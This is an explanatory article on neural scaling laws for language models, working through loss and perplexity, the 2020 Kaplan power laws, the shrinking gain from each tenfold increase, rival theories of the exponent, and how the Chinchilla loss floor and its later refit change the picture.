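# Power-law scaling and the shrinking gain from each tenfold increase in AI model size

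## Loss, model size and the 2020 scaling laws

A neural scaling law is an equation that predicts how well a neural network will perform from its size, the amount of data it learns from and the computation used to train it. The best-known examples concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted such equations to language models whose sizes spanned a factor of about two million. Their equations are power laws, so each tenfold increase in size removes the same fraction of the prediction error, which is a smaller amount each time. How much that matters depends on what the error measures.

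### Next-token prediction and the loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The 2020 models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their training text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token throughout a very large body of text. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

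The loss is the score for this guessing game. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and the model already has the word "I". The calculation below uses made-up probabilities.

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Penalty (minus the natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
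| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The penalties add up to 8.11, and dividing by three tokens gives a loss of 2.70. This average is called cross-entropy. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, just as bits are the unit for base-2 logarithms. A lower loss is better. A second model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 and matched the first everywhere else would have a loss of 2.47.

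The loss uses logarithms because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The loss therefore reflects how probable the model made the entire text. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and the penalty grows without limit as the token's predicted probability approaches zero. A model that had learned nothing and assigned equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats per token.

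Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 15. Loosely, this is the uncertainty of a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. The natural logarithm of the perplexity is the loss, so "log-perplexity" and "loss" are two names for the same number. Perplexity is still used at the frontier of AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers and published the company's own figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes these figures as covering 13 models, all scored on one fixed sample of OpenAI's code.

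That sample was held-out text, which the developer keeps out of training. A model can memorize passages it has trained on, so its score on them would overstate its ability. Even on held-out text, a loss means little unless the reader knows which text was used and how the developer split it into tokens. With longer tokens, the model makes fewer guesses per page, but each guess is harder, so the loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this among the main obstacles to comparing different companies' models. Losses are much easier to compare within one family of models, with the text and tokens fixed, as in the work of Kaplan and colleagues.

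### Parameters, tokens and compute

Model size, written N, is the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters from this count. These form a table that turns each vocabulary entry and each position in the text into a list of numbers. Excluding them put models with different numbers of layers on nearly the same curve instead of on different ones.

D is the amount of training data in tokens. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). The three are tied together by a simple approximation:

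C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. Each token therefore takes about 6N operations, and D tokens take about 6ND. The approximation leaves out the operations that increase with the length of the passage the model looks back over, but these were a small part of the total for most of the models in the 2020 experiments.

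Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single pass through 23 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, the unit Kaplan and colleagues used. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a full day. If a model goes through the same text several times, D in the formula must count every pass. The standard run in the 2020 experiments processed about 131 billion tokens, nearly six times the size of the full dataset.

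### Power laws and straight lines

Two quantities follow a power law when one is proportional to the other raised to a fixed power. Gravity is a familiar case: the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance, so the exponent is −2. For a language model the law has the form

L = (N_c / N)^α

where L is the loss, N_c is a constant and α, the scaling exponent, is a positive number. Because N is in the denominator, the loss falls as the model grows. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

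log L = α log N_c − α log N

The first term on the right is a constant, so a plot of log L against log N is a straight line with slope −α.

A graph with logarithmic axes places 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 at equal distances, so equal steps stand for equal ratios. For example, the power law y = 1,000/√x, which has an exponent of −0.5, gives y values of 1,000, 100 and 10 when x is 1, 100 and 10,000. On ordinary axes, the curve falls steeply and then runs almost flat. On logarithmic axes, the three points lie on a straight line because each hundredfold increase in x divides y by ten.

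Researchers therefore train a series of models, plot the results with both axes logarithmic, check whether the points fall on a straight line, and read the exponent off the slope. A straight line with only the horizontal axis logarithmic would mean that the loss falls by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase. Kaplan and colleagues tried fitting that pattern to their data, but the power law fitted visibly better.

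### The experiments of Kaplan and colleagues

Researchers had used power laws to describe neural network performance before 2020. In the early 1990s, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used power laws from small training runs to predict a digit-reading network's error on 60,000 examples, as described in *Learning Curves*. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported power laws in data size for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition.

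In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues added a systematic study of model size, data and compute together, mostly for the Transformer, the network design used in nearly all large language models since. They trained on WebText2, a collection of web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that somebody found the page worthwhile. It held 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens, of which the researchers reserved 660 million for testing. Model sizes ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding embeddings, and datasets from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion.

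"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also found that a model's shape had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer network with a similar number of parameters. If depth or width had mattered much on its own, an equation using only the number of parameters, N, could not have fitted the results.

Three laws came out of the fits. Each describes the loss when one input is scarce and the others are not.

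| Scarce input | Fitted law | Constant | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (N_c / N)^0.076 | N_c = 8.8 × 10^13 parameters | Ample data; training continues until the loss settles |
| Data | L = (D_c / D)^0.095 | D_c = 5.4 × 10^13 tokens | A large model; training stops when the loss on test text stops falling |
| Compute | L = (C_c / C)^0.050 | C_c = 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days | Ample data, the best model size for the budget, small batches |

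For a model with one billion parameters, N_c / N is 88,000. The law for parameters raises this ratio to the power 0.076, which gives a loss of about 2.4 nats per token. N_c is the model size at which the formula would give a loss of exactly 1, and it is nearly 60,000 times the size of the largest model in the study. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deeper meaning in N_c or the other two constants, because all three depend on how text is split into tokens.

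The conditions in the last column carry a lot of weight. The law for data gives a loss of about 2.8 nats for a dataset of one billion tokens, however large the model. A billion-parameter model with only that much text will therefore not get down to 2.4, and making it larger will not help much, because text has become the bottleneck. Kaplan and colleagues captured the interplay in one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

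Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data. The equation reduces to the law for parameters when data is plentiful, because D_c / D approaches zero, and to the law for data when the model is very large, because the other term approaches zero. As a rule of thumb, the researchers found that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much data to avoid a penalty. They estimated that WebText2 had enough data for models of up to about a billion parameters, and that the largest models in the study were starting to run short of data.

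The exponent of 0.050 for compute assumes the best split between model size and amount of text, since the same compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. It also assumes small batches. A batch is the group of tokens that the model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next, and beyond a certain size, larger batches save time but waste operations. Without the correction for batch size, the measured exponent was 0.057, but Kaplan and colleagues advised using the corrected trend for predictions. Under their best split, ten times the compute allowed for a model about five times larger that processed about twice as much data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study revised this split in 2022.

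### How far the equations can be trusted

The laws fit well within the range of the experiments. The law for parameters held across six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and the law for compute across eight, but the law for data covered only a little over two. Models trained on WebText2 followed nearly the same exponent for parameters when tested on books and Wikipedia, with the loss shifted by a roughly constant amount. This is decent evidence that the trend was not a quirk of one test set, but weaker evidence that it would hold for other training data, since all of the models had learned from the same collection.

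Nobody derived the exponents from first principles. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they lacked "a solid theoretical understanding" of any of their laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. Theories have appeared since. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, for instance, traces part of the loss to interference between the many features that a network has to pack into a limited width. But researchers still obtain scaling laws by training models and fitting curves, and they often leave out details needed to check the fit. Of the 51 papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), 45 gave a quantified law, 28 described how they had fitted their curves and 19 supplied their analysis code. An exponent such as 0.076 is best read as a measurement on one family of models and one kind of text.

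The formulas must also fail at some point, because they imply that loss approaches zero as parameters, data and compute grow. Zero loss would require predicting every token with certainty, which even a perfect model could not do because the same text can continue in different ways. For example, "I really like" could be followed by "chocolate" or "cheese". Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data, but they wrote that "performance must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss".

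Kaplan and colleagues also found a point by which their equations had to break down. Under their best split of compute between model size and data, data grew so slowly that the law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The two curves crossed at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. They suggested that this loss might be a rough estimate of the unpredictability of language, but warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The 2022 Chinchilla fit included a minimum loss as a term in its equation.

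## Equal fractions and shrinking amounts

To see what a tenfold increase in parameters does under the 2020 law for model size, L(N) = (N_c / N)^α with α = 0.076, divide the larger model's loss by the smaller model's:

L(10N) / L(N) = (N_c / 10N)^α ÷ (N_c / N)^α = 10^−α ≈ 0.84

N and N_c both cancel, so the fraction of the loss removed doesn't depend on the starting size. Going from one million parameters to ten million removes 16 percent of the loss, and so does going from one billion to ten billion. For any multiplier k, the ratio of the new loss to the old is k^−α. Kaplan and colleagues gave this ratio as 0.95 for a doubling.

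Each tenfold increase in model size removes 16 percent of the remaining loss and leaves 84 percent, so each gain in nats is 84 percent of the previous one.

The converse is also true: a smooth curve with this property for every multiplier has to be a power law. Suppose that L(kN) = r(k) L(N), where r depends only on k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k and then setting k = 1 gives

N L′(N) = r′(1) L(N)

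Here r′(1) is a fixed number, and it is negative because the loss falls, so it can be written as −α. Then L′(N) / L(N) = −α / N, and integrating gives ln L = −α ln N + constant, which is a power law with exponent α. The condition has to hold for every multiplier, not only ten, because a power law multiplied by a ripple that repeats once per factor of ten would also lose the same fraction with each tenfold increase. The ripple would be visible only in models of intermediate sizes.

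### From 100 million to 1 trillion parameters

The table applies the 2020 law to five model sizes. Its last column is the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gives to the correct next token, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity.

| Parameters | Loss (nats per token) | Gain over the row above (nats) | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
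| 100 million | 2.83 | – | 16.9 | 5.9% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 0.45 | 10.8 | 9.3% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 0.38 | 7.3 | 13.6% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 0.32 | 5.3 | 18.7% |
| 1 trillion | 1.41 | 0.27 | 4.1 | 24.5% |

The last three rows extrapolate beyond the 2020 experiments, and the last two losses are below the 1.7 nats that Kaplan and colleagues tentatively suggested as the unpredictability of language. The rows illustrate the formula but are poor forecasts for any real model with a trillion parameters, partly because the formula has no loss floor.

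Each tenfold increase in model size reduces the loss by the same fraction, but other measures of the same model do not change by a constant fraction. Perplexity falls by 37 percent in the first step and by 24 percent in the last. The typical probability of the correct token rises by 3.4 percentage points in the first step and by 5.8 in the last, so the gains in probability grow. Switching from nats to bits does not change the fractions, because it multiplies every loss by the same number.

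Halving the loss takes almost the whole table. The multiplier k must satisfy k^−α = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/α), which for α = 0.076 is about 9,000. Another halving would take another factor of 9,000, or more than 80 million in all. The other two laws from 2020 give different prices:

| Input multiplied | Exponent | Share of the loss removed by a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
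| Data | 0.095 | 20% | About 1,500 times |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | About 9,000 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | About 1 million times |

Compute has to grow much more than the number of parameters because it also depends on the batch size and the number of training steps. In the efficient training that Kaplan and colleagues modeled, halving the loss takes 9,000 times the parameters, about 27 times as many tokens in each batch and about 2.5 times as many updates to the parameters. Together, these increases multiply compute by roughly 600,000. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.052, close to the 0.050 they measured directly.

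The gap between 600,000 and a million shows why such figures should be treated with caution. Halving the loss multiplies the required compute by 2 raised to the power of 1 divided by the exponent, so small errors in the exponent become large errors in the compute estimate. With the uncorrected exponent of 0.057, halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute.

### Logarithmic and exponential laws

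Two other simple laws would behave very differently. Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in parameters removes the same number of nats from the loss. Under an exponential law, *adding* a fixed number of parameters always removes the same fraction of the loss. The next table extrapolates all three laws after setting them to agree at 100 million and 1 billion parameters.

| Law | Formula | Loss at 10 billion | Loss at 100 billion | Loss at 1 trillion |
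|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | (N_c / N)^α | 1.99 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| Logarithmic | A − B log N | 1.92 | 1.47 | 1.01 |
| Exponential | A e^(−cN) | 0.41 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

If the exponential law held, every additional 900 million parameters would remove 16 percent of the remaining loss, and the loss would be close to zero at a few tens of billions of parameters. Under the logarithmic law, the loss would reach zero at about 170 trillion parameters and then become negative. A negative loss is impossible, so the logarithmic law can only hold over a limited range of model sizes.

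Within a limited range, though, the logarithmic law fits well. It differs from the power law by only 0.07 nats at 10 billion parameters, because a power law with a small exponent is nearly straight when only the horizontal axis is logarithmic. A researcher whose models span a factor of 100 in size could easily mistake one for the other. The 2020 experiments covered a far wider range, which is a large part of why their finding that the power law fits better deserves some trust.

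### The gain from each added parameter

So far the unit of effort has been a tenfold increase. The gain from one more parameter falls much faster. Differentiating the law gives

dL/dN = −αL / N

When N grows tenfold, L drops to 84 percent of its former value and the denominator becomes ten times larger. The gain per added parameter therefore falls to 0.084 times, or about one-twelfth, of what it was. Adding one million parameters lowers the loss by about 0.0021 nats for a model with 100 million parameters, about 0.00018 nats for one with one billion, and about 0.0000001 nats for one with one trillion.

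Most of this decline comes from the growing size of the steps rather than from the power law. Each tenfold increase adds ten times as many parameters as the last, so the gain per added parameter would fall exactly tenfold even under the logarithmic law, where every tenfold increase brings the same gain. Under the power law, it falls twelvefold.

Each tenfold increase in model size thus brings a reduction in loss 16 percent smaller than the one before, while the reduction from adding a single parameter shrinks by 92 percent over the same increase. Both figures are correct, but the first matches more closely the impression given by the usual plots, where a straight line on logarithmic axes can suggest progress without diminishing returns. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this impression deceptive in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*.

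### Why larger models might learn rarer skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for why language models follow a power law in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text takes a very long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as continuing a numbered list or adding two four-digit numbers. They call these units "quanta", by analogy with Max Planck's packets of energy, and assume that a model has either learned a given unit or has not.

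Text calls for some skills far more often than others. A well-trained model learns the most frequently used skills first, because they reduce the loss the most, and a larger model has room for more of them. Number the skills from the most to the least used, and suppose that the share of predictions that depend on skill k follows a power law:

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Each prediction depends on one skill. Its average loss is b if the model lacks the skill and a smaller value, a, if the model has it. A model that has learned the first n skills then has the loss

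L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that still depend on unlearned skills. Replacing the sum with an integral from n to infinity gives a quantity proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and so

L − a ∝ N^−α

The power law in the loss comes straight from the power law in how often text calls for each skill. (The constant a is a loss floor.)

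With α = 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues measured on real models, the thousand most common skills would cover about 46 percent of predictions, the first ten thousand 56 percent, the first hundred thousand 63 percent and the first million 70 percent. Each tenfold increase adds ten times as many new skills as the last one did, but each new skill comes up only about a twelfth as often, so the whole batch contributes less. The gain per added parameter falls by the same factor.

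Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task built to satisfy their assumptions. Part of each input identified one of 500 puzzles, and the answer was whether that puzzle's set of 3 bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. They made some puzzles much more common than others, following a power law, and trained small networks of different widths. On any single puzzle, the networks failed below a certain size and succeeded above it. The average loss over all 500 puzzles fell smoothly and roughly followed the predicted power law, though the results were noisier for network size than for data. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't establish that language has the structure the mechanism requires.

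For that, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly released language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. The six smaller models gave an exponent of 0.083, near the 0.076 from 2020. They left the largest model, which broke the trend, out of the fit. They then took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped together those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. They hoped that tokens in the same group would rely on the same skill. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers.

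If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should fall off as a power law with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The measurement agrees only very loosely with the theory, since an error of 0.2 would allow any scaling exponent between about 0.04 and 0.44.

Other evidence fits the theory less well. On most individual tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most predictions draw on many skills, but they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

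The theory also predicts that if a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the exponent for data should be α / (α + 1), which is always smaller than α, the exponent for parameters. With the 2020 value of α, 0.076, the predicted data exponent is 0.071, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095. This mismatch doesn't clearly refute the theory, because their fits had no loss floor and the theory's exponents apply to the loss above a floor. Still, the quantization model shows how a power law could arise, but it hasn't been established as the explanation for this one.

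### Two rival explanations

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed another explanation for the exponent, based on geometry, in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. In their theory, a network maps its data onto a surface (a manifold) with d dimensions and uses additional parameters to divide that surface into smaller regions. Making the regions half as wide takes 2^d times as many parameters. For common network designs, the loss falls with the fourth power of the width, which gives an exponent of about 4/d. With d = 53, ten thousand times as many parameters would make the regions only 16 percent narrower and halve the loss.

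Sharma and Kaplan found that the theory agreed well with experiments in which they controlled the number of dimensions and trained small networks to imitate other networks. It fit language models less well, since the 2020 exponent implies about 53 dimensions and they measured at least 90. Those figures are consistent with the theory only because 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent. A follow-up, *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), extended the argument to dataset size and again traced the exponents to the dimension of the data.

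In a third account, part of the loss comes from overlap between a model's internal representations. A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, in lists of at most a few thousand numbers, so the representations overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and the length of the lists is the model's width. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argued that the interference between overlapping representations, and the part of the loss it causes, are inversely proportional to the width. In a simplified model, this held for many distributions of feature frequencies, so the power law in the loss did not require the frequencies to follow a power law too.

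Liu and colleagues then fitted four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The loss above a floor was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. None of the other theories has matched real language models as closely in numerical terms, but this exponent is for width and can't be compared directly with 0.076. Their simplified model had no Transformer layers, and they expected depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters. Liu later attributed another part of the loss to those layers, which mainly reduce error by averaging.

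The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the match as support for one interpretation of a model's output layer, but not as proof of what drives the loss throughout the network. It suggests changing the width or the feature statistics and checking whether interference predicts the change in loss. All three theories can produce a power law, so finding one doesn't show which theory is correct. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) makes the general point that a scaling law may summarize what happens without fully explaining what causes it.

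### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

Arguments about whether AI has hit diminishing returns often go wrong because the phrase has at least three meanings. In its weakest sense, it means that the law holds and every tenfold increase removes fewer nats than the one before, as in the first table. Kaplan and colleagues used it this way when they wrote that power laws imply "diminishing returns with increasing scale". In this sense, returns were already diminishing for the smallest model in their study.

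They also used it for the more severe flattening that occurs when one input grows while another stays fixed. The table below uses their combined formula for model size and data to show how quickly this happens, comparing unlimited text with a fixed dataset of 22 billion tokens, about the size of their training set. The constants they fitted for this formula differ a little from those of the law for model size alone.

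| Parameters | Loss with unlimited text | Loss with 22 billion tokens | Share of the loss removed by the last tenfold increase, with 22 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.76 | 2.77 | – |
| 1 billion | 2.32 | 2.37 | 15% |
| 10 billion | 1.95 | 2.12 | 11% |
| 100 billion | 1.63 | 2.02 | 4% |
| 1 trillion | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1% |

With a fixed dataset, each tenfold increase in parameters no longer reduces the loss by the same fraction. The final increase barely lowers it, and no model of any size would get below a loss of about 2.00. More text would fix this. Under the 2020 rule for matching text to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would need nearly 4 trillion tokens.

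The writer Gwern Branwen reserves the phrase "diminishing returns" for a third situation, in which results are "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws", as *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* on Gwern's website defines it. Gwern had made the case at more length in November 2024, in the comments on *the importance of diminishing returns*, an Econlib post by the economist Scott Sumner. Sumner argued that someone who had absorbed ten good economics books would not learn ten times as much from a hundred, and that language models faced the same problem with data. He cited a Bloomberg report that a new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had not performed as well as the company hoped.

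Gwern replied that developers had always known about the diminishing returns Sumner described, measured them in detail and used the resulting power laws to design their models. The rumors mattered because they suggested something worse than diminishing returns, but they were too vague to show what had gone wrong. Training might have become unstable, or the model might have learned less from its text than the laws predicted. It might have predicted text as well as expected but done no better on tests, or done better on tests without users finding it more useful. Only a loss higher than forecast would be evidence against the scaling law itself.

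Gwern also raised the possibility that the new model was just not much bigger. The jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had each involved roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, and a tenfold increase would look modest beside them. Under the 2020 law for compute, a hundredfold increase removes 21 percent of the loss, and a tenfold increase removes 11 percent. A model could therefore disappoint people who expected another jump as large as GPT-4's and still match the law's prediction exactly. To show diminishing returns in Gwern's sense, a developer would have to fit the law to smaller models, forecast the large model's loss from its actual parameters, data and compute, and find that it did worse than forecast.

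## How a loss floor changes the result

Under the 2020 laws, the loss can fall to zero, which cannot happen with real text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a formula with a floor that no model can get below. Under this formula, a tenfold increase in model size removes a constant fraction of the part of the loss that depends on model size, rather than of the total loss.

### Why some loss cannot be removed

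Suppose a passage continues with "chocolate" half the time, "cheese" a quarter of the time and "coffee" a quarter of the time. A perfect model would give exactly those probabilities. Its penalty would be 0.69 nats when the next word was "chocolate" and 1.39 nats otherwise, an average of 1.04 nats. Raising the probability of "chocolate" would lower the penalty half the time but raise it by more the other half. The average of 1.04 nats is the entropy of the next word, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

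A weaker model that gave each of the three words a probability of one third would average 1.10 nats. The extra 0.06 comes from the model's ignorance, and further training could remove it. The same split works for any text. If p is the true probability of each possible next token and q is the model's probability, then

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The left side is the loss. The first term on the right is the entropy, which doesn't depend on the model. The second term is never negative and equals zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Averaged over a body of text, the first term is the irreducible loss, or loss floor, and the second is the reducible loss.

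Some tokens, such as the end of a well-known quotation, are almost certain, while others, such as the name of a character who has just appeared, are very hard to predict. The loss floor averages this uncertainty over all tokens, so it depends on the mix of text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They mainly wanted to know how to split a fixed amount of compute between model size and data, and they used the answer to train a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. One of their three methods was to fit this formula to the final losses:

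L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

With the published constants, it becomes

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

E is the loss floor. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". The second term is the extra loss of a perfectly trained model that has only N parameters. The third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16 nats, so the floor accounts for 87 percent of the total.

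Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E, the loss floor, at 1.69 by fitting it together with the four other constants in their formula. They searched for the five values that brought the predicted losses closest to the observed ones. To keep a few odd training runs from dominating the fit, they used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. E is therefore an extrapolation rather than a direct measurement, and its value depends on the other four constants.

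### The gain from model size with a floor

With unlimited text, the data term vanishes and the loss is 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34. The table gives this loss for four model sizes.

| Parameters | Model-size term (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Gain over the row above (nats) | Share of the model-size term removed | Share of the total loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 2.044 | – | – | – |
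| 10 billion | 0.162 | 1.852 | 0.192 | 54% | 9% |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 1.764 | 0.088 | 54% | 5% |
| 1 trillion | 0.034 | 1.724 | 0.040 | 54% | 2% |

With a loss floor, each tenfold increase in parameters still removes a constant fraction of the reducible loss, but not of the total loss. It multiplies the model-size term by 10^−0.34, or about 0.46, which is a 54 percent reduction, and leaves the floor unchanged. As the model grows, the floor makes up more of the total loss, so each 54 percent reduction lowers the total by a smaller percentage.

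The absolute gains also shrink much faster than under the 2020 law. Each tenfold increase in model size yields 46 percent of the previous gain in nats, compared with 84 percent under that law. An exponent of 0.34 removes a much bigger fraction than 0.076 does, but only from the loss above the floor, which is much smaller than the total loss.

The gains form a geometric series. Write R for the reducible loss at the current model size and r for 10^−α. The next tenfold increase removes R(1 − r), the one after that R(1 − r)r, then R(1 − r)r², and so on. Their sum is

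R(1 − r)(1 + r + r² + …) = R(1 − r) / (1 − r) = R

With a loss floor, further increases in model size can remove only the reducible loss that remains, which is 0.034 nats for a model with one trillion parameters. Under the pure power law of 2020, which has no floor, the remaining reduction at the same size would be 1.41 nats, the model's entire loss. With r = 0.46, the next tenfold increase brings 54 percent of the remaining reduction, compared with 16 percent under the 2020 law.

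A limited supply of text sets a second, higher floor, as it does under the 2020 formula. A model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens could not get below 1.85 nats at any size. If parameters and tokens both grow tenfold, the total reducible loss falls by between 48 and 54 percent, but training takes a hundred times the compute.

### The corrected constants

The constants above come from the published paper and are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they extracted data on 245 training runs from one of the paper's figures. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's color, which limited the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01. They left out five runs that had very little text for their size and unusually high losses, and fitted the same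 formula to the other 240.

| Constant | Published | Unrounded value | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original team made two separate mistakes. First, it rounded the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded values in comments in the paper's source file. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Second, the team averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting software stopped before it had found the best constants. The team confirmed this second mistake.

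The same fault produced confidence intervals that were far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets the best model size for a compute budget. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a second, independent extraction from the figure, which gave an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width.

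The refit barely changes the effect of model size. A tenfold increase in parameters removes 55 percent of the model-size term instead of 54, and the total loss falls by 9, 4 and 2 percent over the three steps in the table. But the refit raises the floor by 0.12 nats, more than three times the most that making a trillion-parameter model larger could still reduce its loss under the published formula.

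Two formulas with such different floors can still describe the same runs because the data term makes up the difference. The next table gives the loss of an unlimited-size model, E + B / D^β, under both sets of constants.

| Training tokens | Published constants, unrounded (nats) | Refit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.275 | 2.276 |
| 100 billion | 1.995 | 2.015 |
| 1 trillion | 1.850 | 1.902 |
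| 10 trillion | 1.775 | 1.854 |

One version has a low loss floor and a data term that falls slowly, while the other has a high floor and a data term that falls fast. The experiments covered 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The two versions are practically identical near the bottom of that range and diverge as the amount of text grows.

### Why different laws can fit the same data

The same kind of trade-off explains how a power law without a floor could look right in 2020. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope of a floored law at any point is

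−d ln L / d ln N = α × (L − E) / L

A researcher who didn't know about the floor would read an exponent off the graph equal to the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. With the published Chinchilla constants and unlimited data, this apparent exponent is 0.107 at 100 million parameters, 0.059 at one billion and 0.007 at one trillion. At about 400 million parameters it equals 0.076, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found. Over a short range, the curve bends so little that a straight line fits well.

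The two laws can also be set side by side for training compute. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rewrites the Chinchilla formula for models with the best split between size and data:

L = 1.69 + 514.5 / C^0.156 + 560.2 / C^0.1512

where C is in FLOP. The table compares it with the 2020 law for compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 2020 law, no floor (nats) | Chinchilla formula (nats) |
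|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.61 |
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.80 |

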